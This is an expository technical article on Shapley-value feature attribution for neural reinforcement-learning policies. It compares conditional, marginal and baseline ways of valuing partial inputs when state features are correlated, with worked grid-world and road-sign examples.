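# Shapley attribution for neural policies: defining the value of partial inputs when features are correlated

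## What Shapley values need from a policy, and why a trained policy does not supply it

Shapley attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, in cooperative game theory, for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the rule to explain predictions, for instance how much of an applicant's loan score comes from income and how much from age. Since at least 2019 they have also applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. There they usually want to explain an action, for instance by identifying which part of a car's observations made it turn right at a junction.

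To calculate Shapley values, we need to know what the policy would do if it could observe only some of its input features, for every possible subset of them. A trained policy gives an output only when it receives all of its features. Researchers have proposed several ways to define the missing outputs, and these can give different explanations of the same action.

### Policies, features and states

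In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(*s*, *a*) that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A neural policy is a neural network that takes the numbers describing the state as input and outputs a probability for each action.

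Those numbers are the state features. They might be the agent's x and y coordinates in a grid world, or the nine squares in tic-tac-toe, each holding X, O or nothing. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) treat the action probability as something the features produce jointly, and ask how much of it each feature accounts for.

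They work with probabilities because averaging the actions themselves often makes no sense. If a program codes left as 0, straight on as 1 and right as 2, the average of left and right is straight on, which the agent may never choose. A policy that applies a continuous torque to a pendulum gives any exact torque a probability of zero, but torques have a meaningful average, so the quantity to divide is the expected action.

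The steady-state distribution is how often each state occurs when an agent follows a given policy in its environment. It plays the same role as the data distribution in supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples), except that it also depends on the agent's own actions.

### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's rule applies to any game with a set of players and a characteristic function *v*, which gives a value to every subset of the players, called a coalition. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Let *v* be 1 for a coalition that can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. Since any two parties together have a majority but no party has one alone, *v* is 1 for every coalition of two or more parties.

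If the parties join one at a time, the first never has a majority, the second always creates one, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and Party C has as much voting power as each of the parties with 49 seats.

For a policy, the players are the state features. A coalition is the set of features that count as known, and *v* gives the probability of the action when only those features are known. The change in *v* when one feature joins a coalition is that feature's gain. The Shapley value of a feature is its gain averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Written out, with *F* for the set of all *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

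$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every coalition *C* that leaves out *i*, and the square bracket holds the gain. The fraction is the share of the *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*, since the earlier features can be arranged in |*C*|! ways and the later ones in (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! ways. With two features, feature 1 gets half its gain when it comes first, *v*({1}) − *v*(∅), plus half its gain when it comes second, *v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2}).

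The case for this formula over others rests on four axioms. For a policy, efficiency means that the credits add up to the action's probability with all features known minus its probability with none known. Linearity means that if an agent follows one policy some fraction of the time and a second policy otherwise, each feature's credit is the average of its credits under the two, weighted by how often the agent follows each. Symmetry means that two features get equal credit if, for every coalition that contains neither, adding one changes its value as much as adding the other. Nullity means that a feature gets no credit if adding it never changes a coalition's value.

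Shapley proved that exactly one division satisfies all four conditions. Beechey and colleagues add that nullity follows from the other three, which looks like a mistake. Splitting the total equally among all the features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it violates nullity because it gives credit to features that never change anything.

The four axioms determine how to divide the credit once *v* has assigned every coalition a value, but they do not determine *v* itself. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) made this point for supervised learning in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They distinguished the model being explained from the function over subsets used in Shapley's formula, and observed that earlier papers had cited Shapley's theorem without justifying their choice of the second function. Different choices gave very different attributions, and Sundararajan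 and Najmi concluded that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem still holds for any fixed *v*. But it does not support the claim that a particular set of attributions is the only fair one unless someone has first defended the *v* used to compute them.

### One value out of 2ⁿ

With *n* features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the full one. A trained policy determines *v* only for the full coalition, where it equals π(*s*, *a*), so even with two features and unlimited computing power, three of the four values would be missing. The number of coalitions is a separate difficulty. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares and 512 coalitions, Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has 65,536, and Connect Four, with 42 squares, has more than four trillion. In *EXPOSURE*, Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) could still enumerate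 every coalition for the first two games. *BXRL* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features.

By the efficiency axiom, the total credit is π(*s*, *a*) − *v*(∅), where *v*(∅) is the value of the empty coalition. The network does not determine *v*(∅) either, so even the total credit to be divided depends on the analyst's choice of *v*(∅).

Unknown features cannot simply be left out, because the network has a fixed number of input slots and computes its output from the numbers in them. Writing a zero in the slot does not help, because zero is normally a value like any other. A velocity of zero, for example, means that the car is standing still, not that its speed is unknown. One could reserve a special marker for "not known", but Beechey and colleagues argue that an agent cannot be expected to interpret the marker that way unless it was trained to. Qian, Guo and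 Zhao (2026), who distil game-playing policies into simpler models, similarly warn in *ReShap* that crude masking can produce inputs unlike any the policy was trained on, and that the resulting attributions may be unreliable.

The problem arose for supervised models before Shapley values were applied to policies. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, start from the fact that a supervised model is undefined on partial input. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that it is unclear what a partial input should be for a standard classifier.

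Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a new policy for each coalition, letting it see only those features. Early work on supervised models took the same approach. For agents, Beechey and colleagues raise two objections besides the compute required. First, learning may fail to converge when the agent sees too little of the state to tell situations apart. Second, even if it converges, the new policy solves a different problem. If the original agent was mediocre, or learned from something other than rewards, a policy trained from scratch to maximize reward using half the features may be a poor guide to how the original agent would behave with half its features missing.

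Software can make this gap easy to miss. SHAP, a popular Python package for Shapley attribution, takes a model, fills in the missing values by some rule, and returns credits. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, list six papers that had applied SHAP directly to an agent's policy. They write that these papers implicitly assumed the state features were independent, because all of SHAP's approximations rest on that assumption, and that none had worked out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent.

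### Two vehicles that turn right

A small example shows how much the missing values matter. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that navigates by road signs. The state has two features, the direction and distance to the destination shown on each sign. At the first junction, the arrow points right, the distance is 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right.

They then consider two agents. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it, and otherwise picks a side at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right-pointing arrow or the figure of 10 miles, and otherwise picks a side at random. The table gives each agent's probability of turning right, followed by the credit each feature receives for that action.

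| Agent | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For Agent A, direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so its average gain is 0.5. Distance changes nothing in either position. For Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds the whole gain of 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. In both rows the credits add up to 1 − 0.5, as the efficiency property requires. The credits for turning left are the same numbers with a minus sign, because whatever makes a right turn more likely makes a left turn less likely by the same amount.

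The two agents behave identically when both features are known. Their explanations differ only because of one cell in the partial-information columns, the probability of turning right when only the distance is known.

If *p* is the probability of turning right when only the direction is known, and *q* is the probability when only the distance is known, the two-feature formula gives direction *p* − *q* more credit than distance. The trained policy does not determine either number. If *v*(∅) stays at 0.5, direction's credit could be anything from −0.25 to 0.75, with distance receiving the remainder. Some values of *p* and *q* describe implausible behavior, such as reliably turning left after seeing only a right-pointing arrow, but the network's responses to complete signs do not rule them out.

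Watching the vehicle drive would not help either, because on the road the network always receives both features. We could cover half the sign and see how a human driver responds, but with a network we can only replace the covered half with another number, and the result depends on which number we choose.

### When features are correlated

The obvious overwriting rules give the same results when features are independent but different results when features are correlated, meaning that the value of one carries information about the value of another.

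The road signs are an extreme case. After turning right at the first junction, the vehicle reaches a second, where the sign points left and the distance is 2 miles. It turns left and the episode ends. The policy visits two states, (right, 10) and (left, 2), and the steady-state distribution gives each a probability of 0.5. Along this route, the arrow and the distance each determine the other.

Suppose that at the first junction the distance is known but the direction is not. We can fill in a right arrow, because a sign reading 10 miles always points right. Or we can ignore the distance and draw an arrow from all the signs the vehicle meets, in which case half the draws give a left arrow at 10 miles. No sign on the route has that combination. It is a composite state, which joins a known feature of one state to the remaining feature of another, and it lies off the data manifold, the set of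 states that can be reached. The network still returns a probability for it, because a network returns an output for any numerical input. But the vehicle never met that state on this route, so the output was never tested there, and it is hard to say what it has to do with why the vehicle turned right at a real sign.

How often such combinations arise depends on the domain. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a random arrangement of Connect Four pieces can still be a valid position if each player has the right number of pieces, whereas a random assortment of pixels is almost never a valid image. With policies, some of the correlation also comes from the agent's own actions. If the vehicle had turned left at the first junction, it would have passed other signs, and directions and distances might have been paired differently. Features can therefore be correlated differently for two policies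 in the same environment, and a combination that is common under one policy may never occur under the other.

Researchers have defined the missing coalition values in roughly four ways. The conditional, or on-manifold, approach averages the policy's output over the states that share the known feature values, weighted by how often those states occur. The marginal, or off-manifold, approach keeps the known values, fills in the rest with sampled or fixed values chosen without regard to the known ones, and runs the network on the resulting composite state. Compromises between the two give the known features some weight without requiring an exact match, for example by averaging over states with similar values. The last approach changes the agent itself by hiding features at random during training, so that the network learns to produce an output for partial inputs as well as complete ones.

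## Averaging the policy over states that match the known features

Beechey and colleagues build most of their 2025 framework on the conditional characteristic function, which averages the policy's outputs over states that the agent visits and that match the known features.

To find *v*(*C*) for an action *a* in a state *s*:

1. Fix the features in *C* at the values they have in *s*. Call these values *s*<sub>C</sub>.
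2. Collect every non-terminal state that has the same values for those features. Terminal states drop out because the agent takes no action in them.
3. Weight each collected state by its steady-state probability, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the probability of action *a* over the collected states, using those weights.

In symbols,

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]=\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{S}^+}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

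Here 𝒮⁺ is the set of non-terminal states. The rescaled weight *p*<sup>π</sup>(*s*′ | *s*<sub>C</sub>) is the probability that an agent following π is in state *s*′, given the known feature values. It is zero for any state that does not match those values.

If all the features are known, only *s* itself matches, so *v* equals π(*s*, *a*), as it should. If none are known, every state matches, and

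$$v(\emptyset)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\bigr],$$

which is the share of all its steps on which the agent takes action *a*. The total credit is therefore the difference between how likely the action is in this state and how often the agent takes it overall. If an agent goes north in every state, *v*(*C*) is 1 for every coalition and no feature gets any credit for going north.

In a small example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent walks clockwise around a 2 × 2 grid. Each square has an index from 1 to 4 and a color, and the agent spends a quarter of its time in each square. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, but the agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. The table shows the coalition values and credits for both actions in square 3.

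| Action in square 3 | Both known | Index only | Color only | Neither known | Credit to index | Credit to color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |

The index identifies the square, but two squares are green, and the agent goes north from one and west from the other. So color gets positive credit for going west in square 3, even though the agent never goes west there.

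Something similar seems to happen in Taxi, a standard test problem in which an agent drives around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The four features are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state that Beechey and colleagues analyze, the taxi drives south toward a waiting passenger, and the destination gets a small negative credit for that move. They suggest that knowing the destination without the passenger's location makes the taxi more likely to head for the destination too early. This is consistent with averaging over matching states, because the passenger is already on board in some of the states with the same destination.

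### The closest function of the known features

Beechey and colleagues justify using the average, rather than some other summary of the matching states, by proving that no other function of the known features is closer to the policy in mean squared error.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a coalition and a set of known values, and write *m* for the conditional average of π(*S*, *a*). Let *g* be any other number we might assign to the coalition. In each matching state, the error splits into two parts:

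$$\pi(S,a)-g=\bigl(\pi(S,a)-m\bigr)+(m-g).$$

Square both sides and average over the matching states. The cross term is 2(*m* − *g*) times the average of π(*S*, *a*) − *m*, and that average is zero because *m* is the mean. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(S,a)-g)^2\mid s_C\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(S,a)-m)^2\mid s_C\bigr]+(m-g)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on *g*, and the second is smallest when *g* = *m*. The same argument works for every set of known values that occurs, and therefore for the whole function. The averages also form a proper policy, since they are never negative and add up to 1 across the actions.

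When *g* = *m*, the remaining error is the variance of the policy's output across the matching states. It is zero only if the policy gives the same output in all of them.

We would get the same average if we replaced squared error with the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's action probabilities, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimizing the absolute error would give the median, which can be quite different. If the agent goes east in a third of the matching cases and north in the rest, the average probability of going east is 1/3 and the median is 0.

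### What the proof supports

Beechey and colleagues interpret the difference between *v*(*C*) and π(*s*, *a*) as a measure of how necessary the unknown features are for reproducing the agent's behavior. The proof supports this interpretation. If *v* changes when a feature joins a coalition, that feature's value provides information about the agent's behavior that the other known features did not.

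The proof does not show that a real agent with missing inputs would act this way. Beechey and colleagues (2023) described the averaged policy as the one that "best tries to match" the original, but the trained network does no such matching. To compute the average, the analyst needs the steady-state distribution and the policy's output in every matching state, neither of which the network has when it selects an action.

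The average can give some probability to an unavailable action. In tic-tac-toe, if a coalition leaves out a square that is already occupied, some matching boards will have that square empty, and the agent may play there. When Beechey and colleagues use the averaged probabilities to compute returns, they recommend setting the probability of unavailable actions to zero and rescaling the rest.

Another of their examples shows that the averaged policy also differs from the best policy for an agent with limited information. An agent starts each episode in one of two squares in the bottom row of a grid, state 1 on the left or state 2 on the right, with equal probability. From state 1 it goes east to state 2, and from state 2 it goes north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Half the episodes include state 1 and all of them include states 2, 3 and 4, so the steady-state probabilities are 1/7 for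 state 1 and 2/7 for each of the others.

If only the *y*-coordinate is known in state 1, the agent could be in state 1 or state 2, and state 2 is twice as likely. The averaged policy therefore goes east with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that we trained an agent with no memory, which sees only *y*, to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. A wrong move in either state wastes a step and leaves the agent in place. If the agent goes east with probability *p*, it spends an average of 1/*p* steps in state 1 in the half of episodes that start there, and 1/(1 − *p*) steps in state 2 in every episode. The average total for the two states, 1/(2*p*) + 1/(1 − *p*), is smallest when *p* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

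So 1/3 is the best imitation of the original agent, and 0.41 gives the best performance with the same information. We can't predict from either number what the original network would do if its *x* input failed. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

### The road signs, worked through

The vehicle from the previous section spends half its time in state (right, 10), where it turns right, and half in state (left, 2), where it turns left.

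At the first sign, the state is (right, 10), and the vehicle always turns right. If we know only that the distance is 10 miles, or only that the arrow points right, this is the only matching state, so the coalition's value is 1. If we know neither feature, both states match, and the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. These values match Agent B's in the earlier example, so each feature again gets a credit of 0.25. The other rows of the table work the same way.

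| State | Action | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither known | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (right, 10) | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (right, 10) | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (left, 2) | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (left, 2) | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Agents A and B differed in one cell, the probability of turning right when only the distance is known. The conditional function fills this cell with a 1 for any network that turns the correct way at these two signs, even one whose output doesn't depend on distance. As Frye and colleagues point out for supervised models, two models that agree everywhere on the data get the same conditional Shapley values, because the calculation evaluates them only on the data.

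The split is equal because the features are redundant. If any one of a state's *n* features is enough to identify the action, the first feature in each ordering gets the whole gain, and averaging over all orderings gives each feature 1/*n* of the total.

We can't find out which features matter most to an agent in general by averaging its conditional credits over the states it visits. In the table, direction's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second, which average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the credit averages to zero over the steady-state distribution for any policy, feature and action. Averaging *v*(*C*) over that distribution gives the overall frequency of the action for every coalition *C*, so every gain averages to zero.

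### The policy helps to set the weights

Retraining a supervised model normally leaves its data unchanged, but retraining a policy can change which states occur. The steady-state distribution also depends on the environment and on where episodes begin.

The grid with two starting squares shows how much the weights matter. The table gives the probability of going east and the resulting credits in state 1, first with the original starting rule and then with every episode starting in state 1. In the second case the agent spends a quarter of its time in each of states 1 to 4.

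| Episodes start in | Both known | *x* only | *y* only | Neither known | Credit to *x* | Credit to *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| State 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The network is identical in both rows, and so is the action it chooses in state 1. Only the frequencies have changed.

The *x*-coordinate identifies state 1 in this example only because of how the agent behaves. A fifth state has the same *x*-coordinate, but as Beechey and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, an optimal agent never enters it. Suppose that after retraining, the agent entered state 5 as often as state 1 and went north from there. Given only *x*, the two states would then be equally likely, and the probability of going east would fall from 1 to 0.5, even if the network's output in state 1 had not changed.

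Retraining a policy can therefore change both the action probabilities being averaged and the weights on the states. A change to how the agent acts in one part of the environment can alter the explanation of an action elsewhere. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one of the main differences from supervised learning and argue that explanations must be updated as the agent learns. They also discuss the case where the only available data come from agents that acted differently from the one being explained. Averaging over those data without a correction would use those agents' weights.

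### States the policy never visits

Rescaling the weights means dividing them by the total steady-state probability of the states that match the known values. If the agent never visits such a state, that total is zero and *v*(*C*) is undefined.

The vehicle never meets a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles, but three of the four coalition values for that sign still exist, because each reading occurs somewhere on the route. The probability of turning right is 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only the arrow known, and 0 with only the distance known. The full coalition has no matching state, but its value *v* is supposed to equal π(*s*, *a*), so we can use the network's output.

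With more features, that repair may not be enough. If a state combines two values that never occur together, every coalition containing both features is undefined. The network can supply a value for the full coalition, but not for the smaller ones. This gap matters because people often most want an explanation when an agent reaches an unusual state. The guarantees Beechey and Şimşek prove for their approximation method likewise cover only states with a positive steady-state probability.

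Rarely visited states cause a related problem. Suppose that the features are continuous, such as positions and velocities measured to many decimal places, and that we look for exact matches in a record of the agent's experience. Fixing even one feature will usually leave only the state we started from. Every coalition except the empty one then has the value π(*s*, *a*), and every feature gets the same credit regardless of what the policy does. Equal credit was reasonable for the road signs, where the features were redundant, but here it only reflects a lack of data. For such features, analysts need to estimate the conditional average with a model or smoothing.

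### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, Beechey and colleagues divide up the expected action. They assume a policy that draws its action from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean μ(*s*) that depends on the state and a variance σ² that does not. The characteristic function averages the means:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]=\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{S}^+}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\mu(s').$$

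When no features are known, this average is the agent's mean action over all the states it visits. The earlier proof also holds with μ in place of π, so the average is the function of the known features closest to the policy's mean in squared error. The corresponding partial-information policy is a Gaussian with this average as its mean and the original variance.

A Gaussian policy centered on the average action can describe the controller's behavior poorly. Suppose a pendulum controller applies a mean torque of +2 in half of the matching states and −2 in the other half. The average is 0, so the Gaussian would mostly apply small torques, which the controller might hardly ever do. Picking a matching state at random and acting as the controller does there would instead give torques clustered around +2 and −2. Both policies have the same expected action, so the credits for the expected action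 are the same. But we can't tell from those credits whether the controller applies small torques or switches between two extremes. Averaging the probabilities of discrete actions avoids this problem, because it gives the same action frequencies as picking a matching state at random.

Averaging the labels of discrete actions is worse, because the result depends on the arbitrary number assigned to each action. With the codes from the previous section, an even split between left (0) and right (2) averages to straight on (1). If we swap the codes for straight on and right, the same behavior averages to 0.5, which is not the code for any action. Beechey and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies applied SHAP to the action a policy selects, and that in discrete domains the averages need not correspond to any valid action.

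The 2025 paper gives no worked example for continuous actions, since that would require estimating the steady-state distribution and the conditional averages in a continuous state space. It includes a definition and a proof for that setting, but no evidence yet about how useful the explanations are.

### From supervised learning to policies

The conditional average came from supervised learning, where the data distribution determines the weights. Early methods estimated it with simplifying assumptions about the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) puts a 2014 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in this group, and lists independence and mixtures of Gaussians among the assumptions. Under independence, the conditional and marginal approaches give the same result, which may be why later papers cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko for both.

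Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argued that the known features should constrain the values filled in for the unknown ones. In their census data, filling in values without regard to the known features could combine a marital status of "never married" with the relationship "husband". They adopted the conditional average because they wanted to add causal knowledge to explanations and thought this required getting the correlations right first.

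In 2020, Frye and colleagues developed ways to learn the conditional average for more complex data. They also stated the squared-error property that Beechey and colleagues later proved for policies. In one supervised test, they used survey data with ten yes-or-no features about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. With so few features, they could estimate the conditional averages directly from people who matched on the known features. These averages predicted the full model's output with a mean squared error of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 when they filled in the unknown features without regard to the known ones.

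They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of those models. The results agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data. This is expected for an accurate classifier, because if the model's output is the true probability of the label given all the features, its conditional average is the true probability given only the known ones.

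In 2023, Beechey and colleagues applied the definition to reinforcement learning as Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). They replaced the data distribution with the distribution of states the agent visits. The 2025 paper added the proof and covered continuous actions.

The agreement with retrained models holds only partly for policies. If we trained a separate model for each coalition to imitate the agent on states it visited, these models would approach the conditional averages with enough data. Training a new agent for each coalition to maximize reward would give different values, as in the grid, where the two values were 0.41 and 1/3.

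## Filling in unknown features from unconditional draws or fixed values

The conditional average is hard to estimate when few or no visited states match the known features. The marginal characteristic function doesn't require matching states because it is computed by running the policy on composite states.

To find *v*(*C*) for an action *a* in a state *s*:

1. Draw a state *s*′ from the steady-state distribution, ignoring the known features.
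2. Build a composite state that has the features in *C* from *s* and the remaining features from *s*′.
3. Run the policy on the composite state and record the probability of action *a*.
4. Repeat for many draws and average the recorded probabilities.

In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues write this as

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(s_C,S_{\bar C},a)\bigr]=\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{S}^+}p^{\pi}(s')\,\pi\bigl(\tau(s,s',C),a\bigr).$$

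Here *C̄* is the set of unknown features, and τ(*s*, *s*′, *C*) is the composite state. For continuous actions, the mean action μ replaces π.

Unlike in the conditional formula, the weights don't depend on the known features, and the policy's input is a composite state instead of a visited one. If all the features are known, the composite is *s*. If none are known, it is *s*′, and the average is the overall frequency of the action, as in the conditional formula. So the total credit is the same under both approaches, and only its division among the features can differ.

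At the first road sign, with only the distance known, half the draws produce the composite state (left, 10). If *r* is the network's probability of turning right in that state, the coalition's value is (1 + *r*)/2, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1, whereas the conditional value was 1.

The unknown features all come from the same draw, so they stay correlated with each other and lose only their correlations with the known features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes two cruder versions from supervised learning. One draws each unknown feature separately from its own distribution, and the other draws it uniformly from its range. Both also break the correlations among the unknown features, which may be why analysts use them less.

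### When the two averages agree

If the known features carry no information about the unknown ones, the marginal and conditional values are equal. To see why, write *u* for a set of values of the unknown features. Every state that matches the known features consists of *s*<sub>C</sub> and some *u*, so the conditional average is

$$\sum_u p^{\pi}(u\mid s_C)\,\pi(s_C,u,a).$$

The marginal average replaces *p*<sup>π</sup>(*u* | *s*<sub>C</sub>) with *p*<sup>π</sup>(*u*), which is equal to it when the unknown features are independent of the known ones. The marginal and conditional averages agree on every coalition, whatever the policy's outputs, only if all the features are independent of each other.

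A grid from Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper meets this condition. States 1 and 2 form the lower row of a 2 × 2 block, and states 3 and 4 form the upper row. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability and always goes north, so it spends a quarter of its time in each state. Its *x*- and *y*-coordinates are therefore independent, and every composite of two visited states is also a visited state.

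This independence depends on the policy. If the agent instead went east from state 1 and then north from state 2, it would never enter state 3, but joining the *x*-coordinate of state 1 to the *y*-coordinate of state 4 would still produce that state. Some composites are not even possible states. In Connect Four, for instance, joining squares from two boards can leave a piece hanging above an empty square.

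The marginal formula gives every coalition a value in any state, including states the agent has never visited, because it never divides by the probability of a match. It also works with continuous features, since we can copy a velocity into any record we have instead of finding another record with exactly the same velocity. However, the network's output is hard to interpret once we have copied the value.

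### A single baseline

Instead of averaging over many draws, we can take the unknown features from one fixed state *b*, called a baseline:

$$v(C)=\pi(s_C,b_{\bar C},a).$$

Using a single baseline requires only one run of the network per coalition. Chen and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values from many separate baselines, so using a single baseline amounts to a marginal calculation with one draw.

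The choice of baseline *b* affects both the total credit and how it is divided among the features. When no features are known, the policy's input is *b*, so the features' credits sum to the action's probability in *s* minus its probability in *b*. A feature with the same value in both states gets no credit, because switching between them never changes the input.

The usual baselines are all zeros or the average of each feature. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with zeros using a linear model that predicts an outcome from height, weight and gender. With male coded as 0, being male gets a credit of zero. With male coded as 1, it gets a credit of −10 for the same person, although the two models make identical predictions.

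Averages avoid that problem in a linear model, but they can produce an input that never occurs in the data, such as a person who is half male and half female. Something similar can happen with a policy. Suppose a pendulum's angle runs from −180 to 180 degrees, with 0 pointing straight up. If the pendulum swings gently around its lowest point, its angles are near −180 and 180, which average to about 0. That average describes a pendulum balanced upright, where a controller might act quite differently.

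Chen and colleagues point out that, in images, pixels that match the baseline get no credit. Partly for this reason, they prefer a distribution of baselines, though we can use a deliberately chosen baseline or group of baselines to answer a narrower question. For example, we could use states with a passenger already on board as the baseline to ask why a taxi goes south in this state compared with what it does in those.

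Swapping the state *s* and the baseline *b* also flips the sign of each feature's credit. If we switch features one at a time from their values in *b* to their values in *s*, then switch them back in the reverse order, we pass through the same composite states in the opposite direction, so each feature's gain changes sign. A feature's credit is the average of its gains over all orders, so it changes sign too.

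Marginal credits therefore average to zero over the steady-state distribution, as conditional credits do. If we draw both the state to explain and the baseline from that distribution, each pair is equally likely in either order, and the credits from the two orders cancel. So a plain average can't rank the features either. Analysts who want a ranking usually average the absolute values.

### Why a placeholder does not mean "unknown"

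A baseline can also use values that mark missing information, such as −1 for a speed that is never negative. A network that wasn't trained with these markers won't treat them as "unknown", because it computes with them as it does with any other number.

The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If speeds run from 0 to 30 meters per second and −1 marks a missing speed, the −1 has almost the same effect as 0, so the network responds roughly as if the car were stationary. A marker of −1,000 would be easier to recognize, but it would push the sum far outside its training range. Neither marker makes the network average over the speeds the car might have.

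Adding an input that is 1 when the speed is unknown and 0 otherwise doesn't help if that input was always 0 during training. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the training signal never changes the new input's weights. They keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if training penalizes large weights. Setting the input to 1 afterward therefore has either an arbitrary effect or almost none.

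Board games have a more natural value for hidden features. Wäldchen and colleagues encode a Connect Four board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the first player's pieces, the second player's pieces and the empty squares. They hide a piece's color by setting its color entries to zero, so its square is zero in all three grids. This pattern never appears in training if a network is trained only on complete boards, where every square has a 1 in exactly one grid.

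When Wäldchen and colleagues hid more and more colors from such a network, its play got worse almost steadily rather than collapsing. So a blank can remove useful information without making the network play erratically. But we can't tell from declining performance whether the action probabilities match those we would get by averaging over the possible colors, and Shapley values depend on those probabilities. Their own solution was to hide colors during training.

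### How marginal values became the default

According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, first defined a coalition's value as a conditional expectation. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee then suggested a marginal expectation, which ignores the dependence between known and unknown features.

The marginal version needs only a set of recorded inputs, called the background data, and the ability to run the model, so nobody has to model the correlations. If the background inputs are a random sample, the estimated coalition values are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Conditional estimates generally lack this guarantee because they rely on a similarity rule or a second model that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that people often use a moderate number of background samples. When the number is small, clustering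 can help the samples cover the data.

Marginal values are the default even though alternatives are available. Of the 24 methods that Chen and colleagues survey, nine use conditional values, eight use marginal values and five use a single baseline, while the other two come from game theory and don't specify how to remove features. But KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, the two methods from the original SHAP paper that apply to neural networks, both use marginal values. KernelSHAP works with any model and recovers Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the coalition values. DeepSHAP uses the structure of a neural network to approximate them faster.

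Beechey and colleagues' claim that all of SHAP's approximations assume independence is slightly too broad, because SHAP includes a version for decision trees that Chen and colleagues classify as conditional. However, that version doesn't help explain a neural policy.

Some researchers now defend marginal values on principle, because a feature that the network never uses always gets zero credit. Many users, though, adopted marginal values because they were the software's default.

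### Early uses on trained policies

In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla used real traffic data to train an agent to control the lights at a roundabout with 11 signal phases. They used SHAP to estimate how road detector readings affected the phase the agent selected. They concluded that a complex policy could be meaningfully explained in terms of traffic volumes and lane occupancy.

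The Shapley values came from a linear explanation model, as in KernelSHAP. Detector readings are unlikely to be independent, since a long queue can cover several detectors at once. Drawing some readings from one moment and the rest from another could produce an input with traffic at the back of a queue and none in the middle.

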